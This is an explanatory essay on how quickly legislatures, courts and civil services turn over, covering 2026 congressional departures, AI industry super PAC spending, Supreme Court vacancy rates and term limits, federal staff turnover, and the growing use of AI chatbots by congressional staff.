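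More than half of the departing representatives chose not to defend their seats. Incumbency was still a strong protection for those who ran again. About 87 per cent of these roughly 370 representatives won, in a year when Democrats made large gains and 37 Republican incumbents lost in November. If a quarter of the House left at every election, members would serve eight years on average, and newcomers would hold a majority after about four years under the seat-renewal formula. In most recent elections, less than a quarter of the House has left.

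The Senate puts only about a third of its seats up for election at a time. In 2026, 35 seats were up, and more than half went to someone other than the sitting senator. The other 65 or so senators did not face election, so even a landslide could not have replaced them.

Green and Hunter give different totals, 102 House freshmen and 21 Senate freshmen, partly because they count people arriving, whereas the AP counted sitting members who were leaving. Their Senate figure includes people who return after a gap, such as Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat in 2024 and won another in 2026. Their House figure excludes returning members, so a former representative who replaces a departing one is not counted. Arrivals can also outnumber departures, because a newcomer may fill a seat already vacated by a death or resignation. Green and Hunter also published on 20 November, before the last defeat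 of an incumbent, Brad Finstad of Minnesota, on 3 December.

Neither count measures how many people are new to Congress as a whole. House members won about half of the open Senate seats, so some Senate freshmen have years of experience in the House.

All this turnover will barely change the Senate's average age. The new Senate will be less than a year younger than the previous one was when it first met, according to New York Times figures quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate’s Average Age Barely Budges* (2026). The reason is that everyone who stays grows two years older between one Congress and the next. Let r be the share of senators who leave, L their average age at the start of the old Congress, and n the average age of their successors at the start of the new one. The chamber's average age then changes by

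2(1 − r) + r(n − L).

When 19% of senators are replaced (r = 0.19), the ageing of those who stay raises the Senate's average age by 1.6 years. Newcomers must be on average 8.5 years younger than the people they replace to cancel this out, and almost 14 years younger to lower the average by a full year. One new senator aged 37, such as James Talarico of Texas, therefore has little effect on the average.

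A legislature's average age can hold steady while all its members are replaced. The average senator is now about 64. If every senator entered at 52 and served for 24 years, with entries evenly spaced, the average would stay at 64, though the whole membership would change every 24 years. A 64-year-old senator in 2026 was born in about 1962, and one in 2050 will have been born in about 1986. Average age is therefore a poor guide to whether a legislature's views are changing, especially if people keep much of what they learned when young.

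### Whether legislators change their votes

Researchers can measure replacement and conversion more directly in a legislature than in an electorate, because roll-call votes record every member's choice. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the standard method, NOMINATE, in the 1980s. It places each legislator and the two possible outcomes of each vote on a line that usually runs from left to right. Members are more likely to vote for the outcome nearer to them, though other influences can also affect their decision.

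Suppose passing a bill would put policy at 0.5 on this line, and rejecting it would leave policy at −0.3. The midpoint is 0.1, so members to the right of 0.1 will mostly vote for the bill and those to the left will mostly vote against it. One vote shows only which side of one midpoint a member is probably on, but hundreds of votes with different midpoints narrow the position down. A computer searches for the set of positions that makes all the recorded votes most probable. A second line represents disputes that divide members differently from the first, such as the mid-twentieth-century conflict over civil rights.

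These scores suggest that American legislators rarely change their ideological positions. Poole and Rosenthal estimate that almost all the change in congressional voting since the Second World War has come from new members replacing those who retired or lost. In *Changing minds?*, Poole (2007) brought together several kinds of evidence that members adopt a consistent ideological position when they enter Congress and then keep it.

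Part of this stability comes from the method. Saunders points out that the usual version of the scores, DW-NOMINATE, allows members to move only smoothly over a career, so a member who moved one way and then back would appear not to have moved. A version that Poole built with Timothy Nokken estimates each member's position separately for each Congress, and it shows movement. Saunders also reports an estimate by the political scientist Sean Theriault that about a third of modern polarisation, the growing distance between the parties, comes from sitting members who moved towards their party's extreme. By other estimates, virtually all of the recent growth comes from replacement, mainly of moderate Republicans by more conservative ones. Replacement is the larger cause on either view, but a third would still be a substantial share.

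Fear of losing a primary is an obvious reason for sitting members to change their positions. Fowler and Fu (2026) tested this using the fact that states hold primaries on different dates, so on any given day in an election year some members have secured their party's nomination and others have not. Members voted more extremely before they had secured it, but the difference was small and explained only about 1 per cent of polarisation in Congress. The test would miss members who adopted a more extreme position years earlier and kept it after the primary.

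A stable score can also hide a complete reversal on a single issue. In 1996 Chuck Schumer, then a representative from New York, voted for the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. In 2022, as leader of the Senate's Democrats, he voted for the law that repealed it. Most Democrats in his chamber voted the same way both times, so his position relative to theirs hardly changed. NOMINATE measures where members stand compared with one another, and it can miss a shift by a whole party. The panel surveys of voters had a similar limitation.

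Legislators might change their minds about AI much faster than their left-right scores suggest, particularly if their party leaders moved first. The subject is new, so many members have no long record to defend, and it does not yet divide the parties neatly. The Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, for example, proposed a state AI transparency bill that the Trump White House pressed him to drop. Members would also depend on advice, some of which may come from AI systems.

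### How long party leaders last

Party leaders influence which proposals reach a vote, so a change of leader can matter more than the replacement of many ordinary members. In the United States, Mitch McConnell led Senate Republicans for 18 years and Nancy Pelosi led House Democrats for 20. McConnell entered Congress in 1985 and Pelosi in 1987, and both are now leaving.

British party leaders usually serve for much shorter periods. The Conservative Party had ten leaders between February 1975, when Margaret Thatcher took over, and November 2024, when Rishi Sunak stepped down. They served five years on average, but Thatcher and David Cameron account for more than half of the combined time, and the median was three years. Liz Truss led the party for seven weeks. The six Labour leaders between 1983 and 2020 averaged about six years each.

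In Britain, the prime minister is normally the leader of the largest party in the House of Commons, and that party can change its leader without a general election. The Commons elected in December 2019 had three prime ministers, although most of its members stayed the same. The second, Liz Truss, announced large tax cuts in September 2022 and abandoned most of them within four weeks, after financial markets reacted badly. Tax policy therefore reversed twice in about two months without significant turnover among legislators.

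British leaders also have more power over nominations than American ones. In September 2019 Boris Johnson expelled 21 MPs from the parliamentary Conservative party after they voted against the government over Brexit. He later readmitted ten, but the rest could not stand as Conservatives at the next election. A leader with this power can press members to change their votes and replace those who refuse. Voters can also replace members quickly. At the July 2024 general election, 335 of the 650 MPs elected had never sat in the Commons.

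AI owners who persuaded a British prime minister could get a decision quickly, without waiting for a new cohort of legislators, but they might have to persuade a successor three years later. In the United States, they would need the support of more people, but those people might stay in office for decades.

### AI money and open seats

Outsiders have their best chance to shape the next cohort of legislators when a seat is open, because there is no incumbent to beat and the winner gains an incumbent's advantages. Jerry Nadler, whose retirement opened New York's 12th district in 2026, had been in the House since 1992. If his successor serves as long as he did and votes as consistently as Poole's evidence suggests, the result of the primary to replace him will affect legislation until about 2060.

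AI owners and investors have funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Both networks support Democrats and Republicans. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

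Most of this money went to primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to trace $50.7 million of the two networks' primary spending. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future looked for open seats in safe districts. Fox News reported that the group had pledged $1.5 million to Republican candidates in three reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa where the incumbent was leaving.

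The most expensive of these contests was the Democratic primary for Nadler's seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Estimates of outside spending for Bores range from $15 million, for Public First alone, to the $21 million that Leading the Future alleged in a statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. But Lasher, also a state legislator, had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

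Leading the Future therefore got the defeat it wanted, but probably not a more sympathetic legislator. The result also does not show that its money beat Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that Lasher was expected to win and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. Calvin advocates regulation, so he has an interest in arguing that the attacks helped Bores, and the polls conflicted. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that in March, after almost $2 million of attack advertisements, Public First's poll put Bores in the lead with 20 per cent, while Leading the Future's put him at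 11.

The record of the cryptocurrency industry, whose committee, Fairshake, was the model for Leading the Future, is better evidence for the power of money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto committees spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, of which $30.8 million went to winning campaigns. The winners included candidates for the seats that McConnell and the former House majority leader Steny Hoyer were giving up. But the committees also spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton, who won both the primary and the general election for an open Senate seat in Illinois.

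A high win rate on its own is weak evidence of influence, because a committee can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. According to White's figures, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A committee with no influence that backed the same 74 favourites and won half of the other races by luck would have won 83 of 92, or 90 per cent.

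The general election went badly for the crypto and AI industries. According to Stan, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The side that crypto and AI committees supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this came from crypto groups, which spent $64 million trying unsuccessfully to keep Brown out of the Senate.

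Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost heavily, and they might have done worse without the money. But tens of millions of dollars could not overcome a strong national swing. New York City's 2025 primaries suggest that money works better in less prominent contests. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) reports that super PACs failed in eight major contests there, including the race for mayor, and that their four successes were all in competitive city council races. An open House primary may be easier to influence than a Senate election, because it has far fewer voters and they cannot use party labels to choose.

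Campaign money could also change the behaviour of legislators who keep their seats. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these committees partly aim to send a signal to other politicians. Members who expect an expensive attack for regulating AI may avoid the subject, and election results won't show this. White thinks Fairshake's leverage in Congress came largely from this kind of fear, and that its losses in 2026 have weakened that leverage. Lasher, for example, told both AI camps in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them.

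The threat is probably most effective when voters pay little attention to an issue. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th out of 39. A legislator who sides with donors on such an issue risks few votes. But on the day of the 2026 general election, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, where they could judge the question without also weighing a candidate's party and record.

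## Judges and career officials

Voters can remove a legislator at the next election, but most judges and career officials have protected tenure, so a change of government is not in itself a ground for removing them. A new government that wants different people in these posts must wait for the current holders to retire, resign or die, and it must still be in power when they do.

### Why governments protect some posts

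A judge who can be fired for ruling against the government has a reason to rule in its favour. English judges served at the monarch's pleasure until 1701, when Parliament gave them secure tenure. The US Constitution followed that example and lets federal judges serve "during good Behaviour". In practice they serve until they die or choose to retire, since Congress can remove them only by impeachment.

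Career officials have protection for a different reason. Under the nineteenth-century "spoils system", each new president gave government jobs to supporters. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, write that Congress created the civil service to limit the resulting disruption. Nearly 3,000 top managers still leave when the presidency changes hands, but political appointees hold only about 0.24 per cent of federal positions. The career officials below them generally gain protection after one or two years on probation. According to Legis1, a rule that took effect in September 2026 restricts probationary staff's right to appeal against dismissal.

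### How often Supreme Court seats open

Calabresi and Lindgren (2006), in *Term Limits for the Supreme Court*, found that justices who left the Court between 1789 and 1970 had served 14.9 years on average, while those who left between 1971 and January 2006 had served 26.1. Hilbink (2024), in *Life Tenure for U.S. Supreme Court Justices Is a Global Oddity*, puts the average since 1993 at 28 years. *Americans (And Some Justices) Agree*, by Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for term limits, gives nearly the same figure for the period since 1970.

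Justices now serve longer because they leave later in life. Their average age on leaving rose from 68.3 before 1970 to 78.7 afterwards. Their average age on joining the court, calculated by subtracting average tenure from these ages, was about 53 in both periods.

According to SCOTUSblog's *Life Tenure, Term Limits, and Supreme Court Justices*, nearly every argument for ending life tenure relies on the claim that justices now serve longer than ever. Calabresi and Lindgren compared justices who left between 1941 and 1970 with those who left later, but the later group contained only 12 people, and two of the longest-serving justices in history, Hugo Black and William Douglas, left soon after 1970. They therefore tried moving everyone who left between 1971 and 1975 into the earlier group. The average tenure was then 15 years for the earlier group and 25.1 for the later one, still a gap of about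 ten years. Long tenures are not entirely new, though, as justices who left between 1821 and 1850 had served 20.8 years on average.

On the nine-member US Supreme Court, an average tenure of 14.9 years produces a vacancy every 1.7 years, so the five vacancies needed for a completely new majority take about 8 years. If justices serve 28 years on average, a seat opens every 3.1 years and five vacancies take more than 15. The actual gaps between vacancies were similar, averaging 1.6 to 1.8 years from 1881 to 1970 and 3.1 years from 1971 to 2006.

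The gaps between Supreme Court vacancies also vary a great deal, so a government's influence over the court depends partly on luck. No seat opened between August 1994 and September 2005. After Congress fixed the court at nine members in 1869, only one of the next 27 presidential terms passed without an appointment, but three of the following seven did. Barack Obama filled no seats in his second term, while Donald Trump filled three in his first.

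### Dahl's argument

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), argued that the US Supreme Court seldom resists a governing majority for long. Presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average, so each could expect to make about two appointments in a term. If those two did not tip a normally divided court, the appointments from a second term almost certainly would. Presidents rarely choose people who oppose their policies, and the Senate would be unlikely to confirm a nominee who clearly disagreed with its majority. The court's dominant views were therefore "never for long out of line" with those of the "lawmaking majority", Dahl's term for the president and majorities in both houses of Congress.

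Dahl checked this against 38 cases in which the court struck down a federal law within four years of its passage, when the majority behind the law was probably still in power. Twenty-three of these cases concerned a major policy, and Congress and the president eventually got the result they wanted in 17 of them. In the other six, they had changed their own policy or the outcome was unclear.

Some of these victories took a long time. Congress outlawed child labour in 1916, under President Woodrow Wilson, and the court struck the law down in 1918 by five votes to four. The majority included James McReynolds, whom Wilson had appointed. The court blocked a second law, based on taxation, in 1922, and too few states then ratified a constitutional amendment. Congress passed a new law in 1938, and the court accepted it in 1941, 25 years after the first law. The federal income tax took 18 years to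 overcome a similar defeat.

The turnover Dahl relied on has since slowed. With a vacancy every 3.1 years, a president can expect 1.3 appointments in a four-year term, or 2.6 in two terms. At that rate, five vacancies take longer than any party has held the presidency continuously since 1953. A governing majority may therefore lose power long before it has remade the court. But it may need fewer than five new justices, depending on how the court is split. Republican presidents appointed six of the current nine, so a Democratic majority wanting to change the court's direction would probably have to replace two of them.

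### The shift of 1937

Dahl's conclusion could still hold if justices change their rulings without being replaced, and something like this happened in 1937. Franklin Roosevelt had no vacancy to fill in his first four years as president, which Dahl considered unusually bad luck. During that time the court struck down 11 measures from the New Deal, his programme of economic reform, within two years of their passage. Roosevelt won re-election by a landslide in November 1936. The following February he asked Congress to let him add up to six justices, one for each sitting justice over 70 who did not retire.

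On 29 March 1937 the court upheld a minimum-wage law from Washington State by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts, who had voted to strike down a similar New York law ten months earlier, supplied the fifth vote. Two weeks later the same five justices upheld the National Labor Relations Act, a central New Deal law. The court had the same nine members throughout. The first to leave, Willis Van Devanter, announced his retirement in May.

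The law therefore changed because one justice changed his position, though his reasons are less certain. The plan to enlarge the court cannot fully explain his vote on the minimum wage, because the justices first voted on the case in December 1936, after Roosevelt's landslide but before he announced the plan. Political scientists call judges "strategic" when they consider how other branches of government will respond to a ruling, and *The Supreme Court as a Strategic National Policy Maker* (Epstein, Knight and Martin, 2001) applies the term to the court as a whole. If justices behave this way, a strong and determined government can change rulings much faster than vacancies would allow.

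Replacement still made the change secure. Congress never passed Roosevelt's plan, but he had appointed five justices by the end of his second term. If Roberts had changed his mind again in the spring of 1937, he could have reversed the shift, but four years later his vote was no longer decisive. Conversion was also unusually easy in 1937 because the court was so evenly divided that one justice could change the majority. On today's court, two justices would have to change their votes.

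### Timed retirements

Dahl treated vacancies as largely a matter of chance, but healthy justices can choose when to leave. If they always wait for a president and Senate who will appoint someone like-minded, a seat can change hands without changing the court's views.

Six justices have left the US Supreme Court since February 2006. Four retired under a president from the party they usually sided with in divided cases: David Souter and John Paul Stevens under Obama, Anthony Kennedy under Trump, and Stephen Breyer under Biden. The other two, Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, died in office. Scalia died under Obama, but the Republican Senate refused to consider Obama's nominee, and Trump later filled the seat. Only Ginsburg's seat passed from one side to the other, although Kennedy's successor was more reliably conservative than he had been. The Court's balance therefore changed much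 less over twenty years than one might expect from six new justices.

Justice Samuel Alito faced the same calculation in 2026. In August he confirmed that he would stay for another term (ABC News, *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court*, 2026). In October, Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026) noted that Democrats could hold any vacancy open if they won back the Senate. Republicans were weighing whether Alito and Clarence Thomas might retire straight after the November elections, according to Politico reporting cited in Raw Story's *Threat of abrupt Alito and Thomas retirements has conservatives panicked over backlash* (2026). That would have let the outgoing Senate try to confirm their successors before January. After the elections, *Trumpy Justice Spills on Retirement Plan After Midterms Mess* (Vaillancourt, 2026) reported that Alito had acknowledged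 pressure to step aside.

### Fixed terms and retirement ages

No other major democracy gives life tenure to the high court judges who hear constitutional cases, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Supreme Court Term Limits*. Judges on Germany's Constitutional Court serve a single term of 12 years and must leave at 68 if that comes sooner. Justices of the UK Supreme Court must retire at 75. The table applies several such rules to a court of nine, assuming that judges join at 53 and stay as long as the rule allows:

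| Rule | Years served | Years between vacancies | Years for five vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life tenure (recent US average) | 28 | 3.1 | 15.6 |
| Retirement at 75 | 22 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Single 18-year term | 18 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Retirement at 70 | 17 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| Single 12-year term | 12 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Calabresi and Lindgren propose 18-year terms for US Supreme Court justices, staggered so that one ends every two years. Each president would appoint two justices per term, so even a two-term president could not appoint a majority. A party would have to win three presidential elections in a row to do so. Justices would have little to gain from timing their retirements, and a government would know in advance how long it had to wait for a vacancy. But the plan exempts sitting justices, so decades might pass before it fully applied.

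A retirement age gives presidents a reason to nominate younger people, since someone who joins at 43 serves ten years longer than someone who joins at 53. Life tenure has the same flaw, and Fix the Court complains that the party in charge already looks for the youngest nominee it can find. Governments have also lowered retirement ages for sitting judges to clear out a court quickly.

### How quickly career officials are replaced

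Bolton and colleagues examined the records of 3.5 million civilian federal employees outside the defence departments from 1988 to 2011. In an average year, 6.2 per cent of them left the government. The rate was 8 per cent among career senior executives, the top layer of permanent managers. If everyone were equally likely to leave, a five-year AI transition would replace about 27 per cent of the staff and 34 per cent of the senior executives. Replacing half of the staff would take about 11 years, less time than it now takes for five Supreme Court vacancies to arise.

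A new senior executive is not necessarily an outsider. Bolton and colleagues found that at least 38 per cent of career senior executives had previously worked in the three civil service grades just below. New leaders may therefore have spent years absorbing the habits of the people they succeed.

The federal workforce is also relatively old. Only 7.9 per cent of federal employees were under 30 in January 2026, compared with 19.4 per cent of the American labour force, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026). About 40 per cent were 50 or older. Many of them will reach retirement age within 15 years, so many staff would be replaced during a long AI transition even if no government tried to speed up the turnover.

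When many staff leave an institution but few are hired, it renews slowly and newcomers can do little to change its average view. This happened in 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Figures in Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026) imply that departures rose from about 8 per cent of the workforce in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2025. Hiring fell by more than half, to 116,912, and the share of employees with less than two years' service dropped from 16.2 to 10.3 per cent. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, shows a similar imbalance at 22 large agencies, where 17.6 per cent of staff left and new hires equalled only 5.9 per cent.

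### Officials who disagree with the president

Officials who dislike a new president's policies could resign, which would speed up replacement. To find out how many do, Bolton and colleagues compared departures in the first year of each presidency with those in other years. They allowed for differences in age, education, occupation, agency and local unemployment. They also counted an agency as mismatched if experts in a survey had rated it liberal and the president was a Republican, or conservative and the president was a Democrat.

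A new president raised the yearly departure rate of senior executives from 7.7 to 9.3 per cent, or about 110 extra departures among 7,000 people. Staff as a whole were slightly less likely to leave in that year. Senior executives also left more often when the president disagreed with their agency's mission, mostly during the president's first three years. Even in the worst case that Bolton and colleagues modelled, where a new president disagreed with an agency's mission and gave its work low priority, about 26 per cent of its senior executives would leave within three years, compared with 20 per cent under the most favourable conditions.

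Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data to identify the party leanings of almost two million people. Democrats made up about 80 per cent of political appointees under Bill Clinton and Obama but only about 30 per cent under George W. Bush and Trump. Elections hardly changed the share of Democrats among career officials. Presidents had slightly more influence over new appointments to the senior executive service, where new executives were about 10 per cent more likely to be Republicans under a Republican president.

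The researchers then tested whether officials work less well under a president from the other party. They examined 1.08 million contracts for services and construction work, handled between 2004 and 2019 by 15,187 procurement officers, who choose suppliers and monitor their work. They compared contracts that the same officer handled under presidents of each party, so lasting differences in ability between officers could not explain the result.

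The average contract cost 18.6 per cent more than planned. Overruns were 1.1 percentage points higher, or about $11,000 on a $1 million contract, when the procurement officer and the president came from different parties. The effect was concentrated in contracts worth at least $25,000, and complex contracts were also more likely to run late. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers received harder work under the other party. In separate surveys, federal employees reported less effort and weaker attachment to their agency's mission when the other party held the White House. Low morale is therefore a more likely explanation than deliberate obstruction. The results may not apply to military contracts, which the researchers had to exclude.

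### What judges and officials can hold back

Career officials can slow a policy by working less hard on it, but the procurement results suggest that the effect is usually small. They have more influence through advice, because their political superiors often know much less about the work. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*, nearly a quarter of the second Trump administration's appointees in posts that need no Senate approval had already left, almost half of them after less than a year. A new appointee may not realise that an official has left out a workable option. Presidents who distrust career staff can shut them out of decisions, but they then lose their knowledge.

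Officials can also refuse an instruction or disclose it to others. Refusal is most effective when the order is illegal or when the law requires a particular official's approval. Disclosure can alert legislators, journalists and people who might sue, but it changes nothing unless they act. Spenkuch and colleagues cite reports that when the administration was rolling back environmental rules during Trump's first term, some Environmental Protection Agency staff refused to comply, others leaked confidential information, and others left.

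Officials can rarely use these powers to block a policy outright. A superior can usually reassign an official who objects to a lawful instruction and find someone else to carry it out. Officials cannot stop Congress from changing the law or abolishing their programme. They can probably delay a determined government for months or a few years, but seldom for decades.

Judges can stop a policy outright, but they must wait for someone to bring a case, and a higher court can overrule them. In 2025 federal district judges paused several of the Trump administration's staff cuts. The Supreme Court lifted two of these orders. An appeals court suspended another and later ruled that the states that sued had no right to do so. The views of the nine justices can therefore matter more than those of hundreds of lower judges.

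### Protected posts in a shift toward AI owners

AI owners would need the cooperation of judges and career officials for some of the ways they might gain power. Procurement officers handle government contracts for AI systems, and losing bidders can challenge the award. Career lawyers and economists investigate proposed mergers between AI companies, and in the United States they usually have to persuade a judge to block one. If an agency handed decisions about benefits or permits to a company's AI system, people who lost out could ask a court to rule this unlawful.

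The last kind of challenge has a precedent from 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down a part of the New Deal that let industrial groups write "codes of fair competition" for their own industries. The justices who obstructed Roosevelt's reforms thus also stopped a transfer of public power to private companies. Dahl writes, though, that the policy had become an embarrassment to Roosevelt, who was relieved to lose it.

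Career officials would probably be a weaker barrier. If staff who disliked an AI contract behaved like the procurement officers in Spenkuch and colleagues' study, the government would pay about 1 per cent more and still get the system. Fewer people are also left to examine such deals. The federal government lost 6,608 general attorneys and 13,986 information technology managers in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Those who remain, like judges and their clerks, may come to rely on AI systems for some of their work.

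The same protection would delay a response to AI owners' power. If Congress passed a law to break up the largest AI companies or limit the computing power that one owner could hold, the companies could challenge it before judges appointed by earlier governments. A hostile court can strike down major laws within two years, as in the New Deal cases, and recovering from such rulings can take a generation, as in the child labour cases. At the recent rate, the Supreme Court would have nine or ten vacancies in a thirty-year AI transition but only one or two in a five-year transition. In the shorter transition, most of the current justices would therefore rule on both the shift and any attempt to reverse it.

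Protected tenure for judges and career officials may delay limits on AI companies without delaying the companies' gains in power. The companies can gain power through private sales that need no official's approval, while limits on them would normally take a new law or regulation.

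## When staff work and advice pass to AI systems

Judges, legislators and ministers depend on assistants who read documents, draft text and recommend decisions. Most of these assistants leave long before the people they serve. If AI systems took over their work, the advice could change overnight while the office-holders stayed the same, and the company supplying the systems could decide how it changed. The effect would depend on how much advisers influence decisions now.

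### How much advisers influence decisions

Each US Supreme Court justice usually hires four law clerks a year, mostly recent graduates of elite law schools. The clerks help choose which cases the court will hear, write memos on them and draft opinions. William Rehnquist, who clerked at the court and later became chief justice, thought it unreasonable to suppose that a justice would abandon his own view of the law because a "stripling clerk" told him to.

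Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, tested whether clerks nevertheless change votes. Justices tend to hire clerks who agree with them, so a match between a clerk's politics and a justice's votes proves little. But justices also choose their clerks a year or two before the job starts. A new group of clerks therefore reflects what the justice thought when hiring them, and not any later change of mind. The researchers compared each justice's consecutive terms:

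Δy = βΔc + justice's trend + term effect.

Δy is the change in the share of the justice's votes that were conservative, Δc is the change in the average politics of the justice's clerks, and β measures the clerks' influence. The trend accounts for justices who drift steadily in one direction, and the term effect accounts for anything that moved the whole court that year. The votes came from cases decided between 1960 and 2009. The researchers inferred the clerks' politics from political donations, which 72 per cent of the 1,599 clerks had made.

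The estimated β was 0.01, meaning that the share of conservative votes rose by one percentage point when a justice's clerks were one unit more conservative. A unit is one standard deviation among American donors. A typical justice's most conservative group of clerks was about two units to the right of the most liberal group, which implies 2 more conservative votes in every 100, or 4 per cent more than average.

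The effect was much larger in important cases. The same swing in clerks' politics produced 17 per cent more conservative votes in cases that reached the front page of the New York Times, 22 per cent more in those that experts rated as legally significant, and 12 per cent more when the justices were closely divided. In minor cases the effect was close to zero. Bonica and colleagues think that clerks mainly work by persuasion, because justices who left decisions to their clerks would probably do so when little was at stake. Their measure of clerks' politics may be inaccurate, because few clerks had donated before their clerkship and some may have changed their politics afterwards.

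In Congress, staff write most bills and advise members how to vote. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) asked whether two offices become more alike when the same person has worked for both. They identified these links from employment records for the seven Congresses between 1997 and 2010. Members who had shared a senior aide were slightly more similar in how far their bills advanced through the House. If the members linked to a representative scored one point higher on this measure, the representative's predicted score rose by 0.043 points. The equivalent increase for voting records was 0.028, but the researchers found it only when they also counted links through policy staff.

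These effects are small and may arise partly because aides move between members who were already alike. The researchers checked this with links that should have no effect, such as shared junior staff and aides who would move only in a later Congress. On average these links showed no reliable effect, but the results were too imprecise to rule out that the members' existing similarity explains part of the effects. A similar test in the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico found that sharing staff had no consistent effect on voting.

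Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, found a larger staff influence on how much legislation an office produces. They followed about 2,800 House aides who changed offices between 2016 and 2022, and checked whether bills increased in the office an aide joined and decreased in the one the aide left. Staff accounted for at least 40 per cent of the gap in bills between high- and low-performing offices. Representatives accounted for most of the ideological distance between the parties, while staff pulled the more extreme offices towards the middle of their own party. On less partisan subjects, however, staff accounted for about 80 per cent of the ideological differences in bills. AI is still one of these subjects, so aides may have more say over the first AI laws than over laws on taxes or abortion.

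Human advice is also often wrong. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior congressional aides in August 2016 what percentage of their constituents supported each of five policies. They compared the answers with estimates for each state and district from large opinion surveys. Of the aides who answered, 91 per cent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

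The aides' errors tended to follow their own opinions, and were larger among those with more contact with business and conservative groups. In an experiment that hid each aide's individual answer, about 45 per cent indicated that they had changed their mind about legislation after a group donated to their member. Only 101 aides took part, a response rate of 9.6 per cent, and the survey did not measure whether their mistakes changed any law. Still, it gives a reason to welcome AI advice, because a chatbot with access to good polling could correct errors that most senior aides seem to share.

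### Where governments already use AI

In the summer of 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, filed a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. The summary still contained a timestamp and the words "Claude responded". The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes aides using chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' letters, draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026. House staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

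The Senate has approved fewer tools. FedScoop reports that each Senate employee can have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, in addition to the Copilot built into the chamber's software. But Senate offices are not allowed to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). Senators who want to regulate those tools cannot have their staff try them at work, so they probably rely more on what the companies and outside experts tell them.

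In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran two Congresses' worth of speeches and bills through software that detects AI-written text. In the latest three months of the sample, AI had written about a quarter of the documents that members submitted to the Congressional Record. Many of these are congratulations and tributes. AI had written most of the text in only 3 per cent of floor speeches, although members used it to help with others.

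Lawyers in the House's Office of Legislative Counsel turn members' proposals into precise legal text. Aides and outside groups now send them chatbot-drafted bills. One adviser to the office told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would writing the bills themselves (Stan 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists wrong terms and incorrect citations among the mistakes.

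Requests to the office were 72 per cent higher in 2025 than two years earlier, according to Gizmodo, but that figure does not show how much of the rise came from AI. The office was busy before chatbots became common. It prepared 30,494 bills during the Congress of 2023 and 2024, almost three times as many as members introduced. It has also hired so many new lawyers that the average experience of its legal staff has fallen by 22 per cent since the Congress elected in 2018, and 58 per cent of its lawyers have served for less than ten years. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the problem as part of a much longer loss of expertise in Congress.

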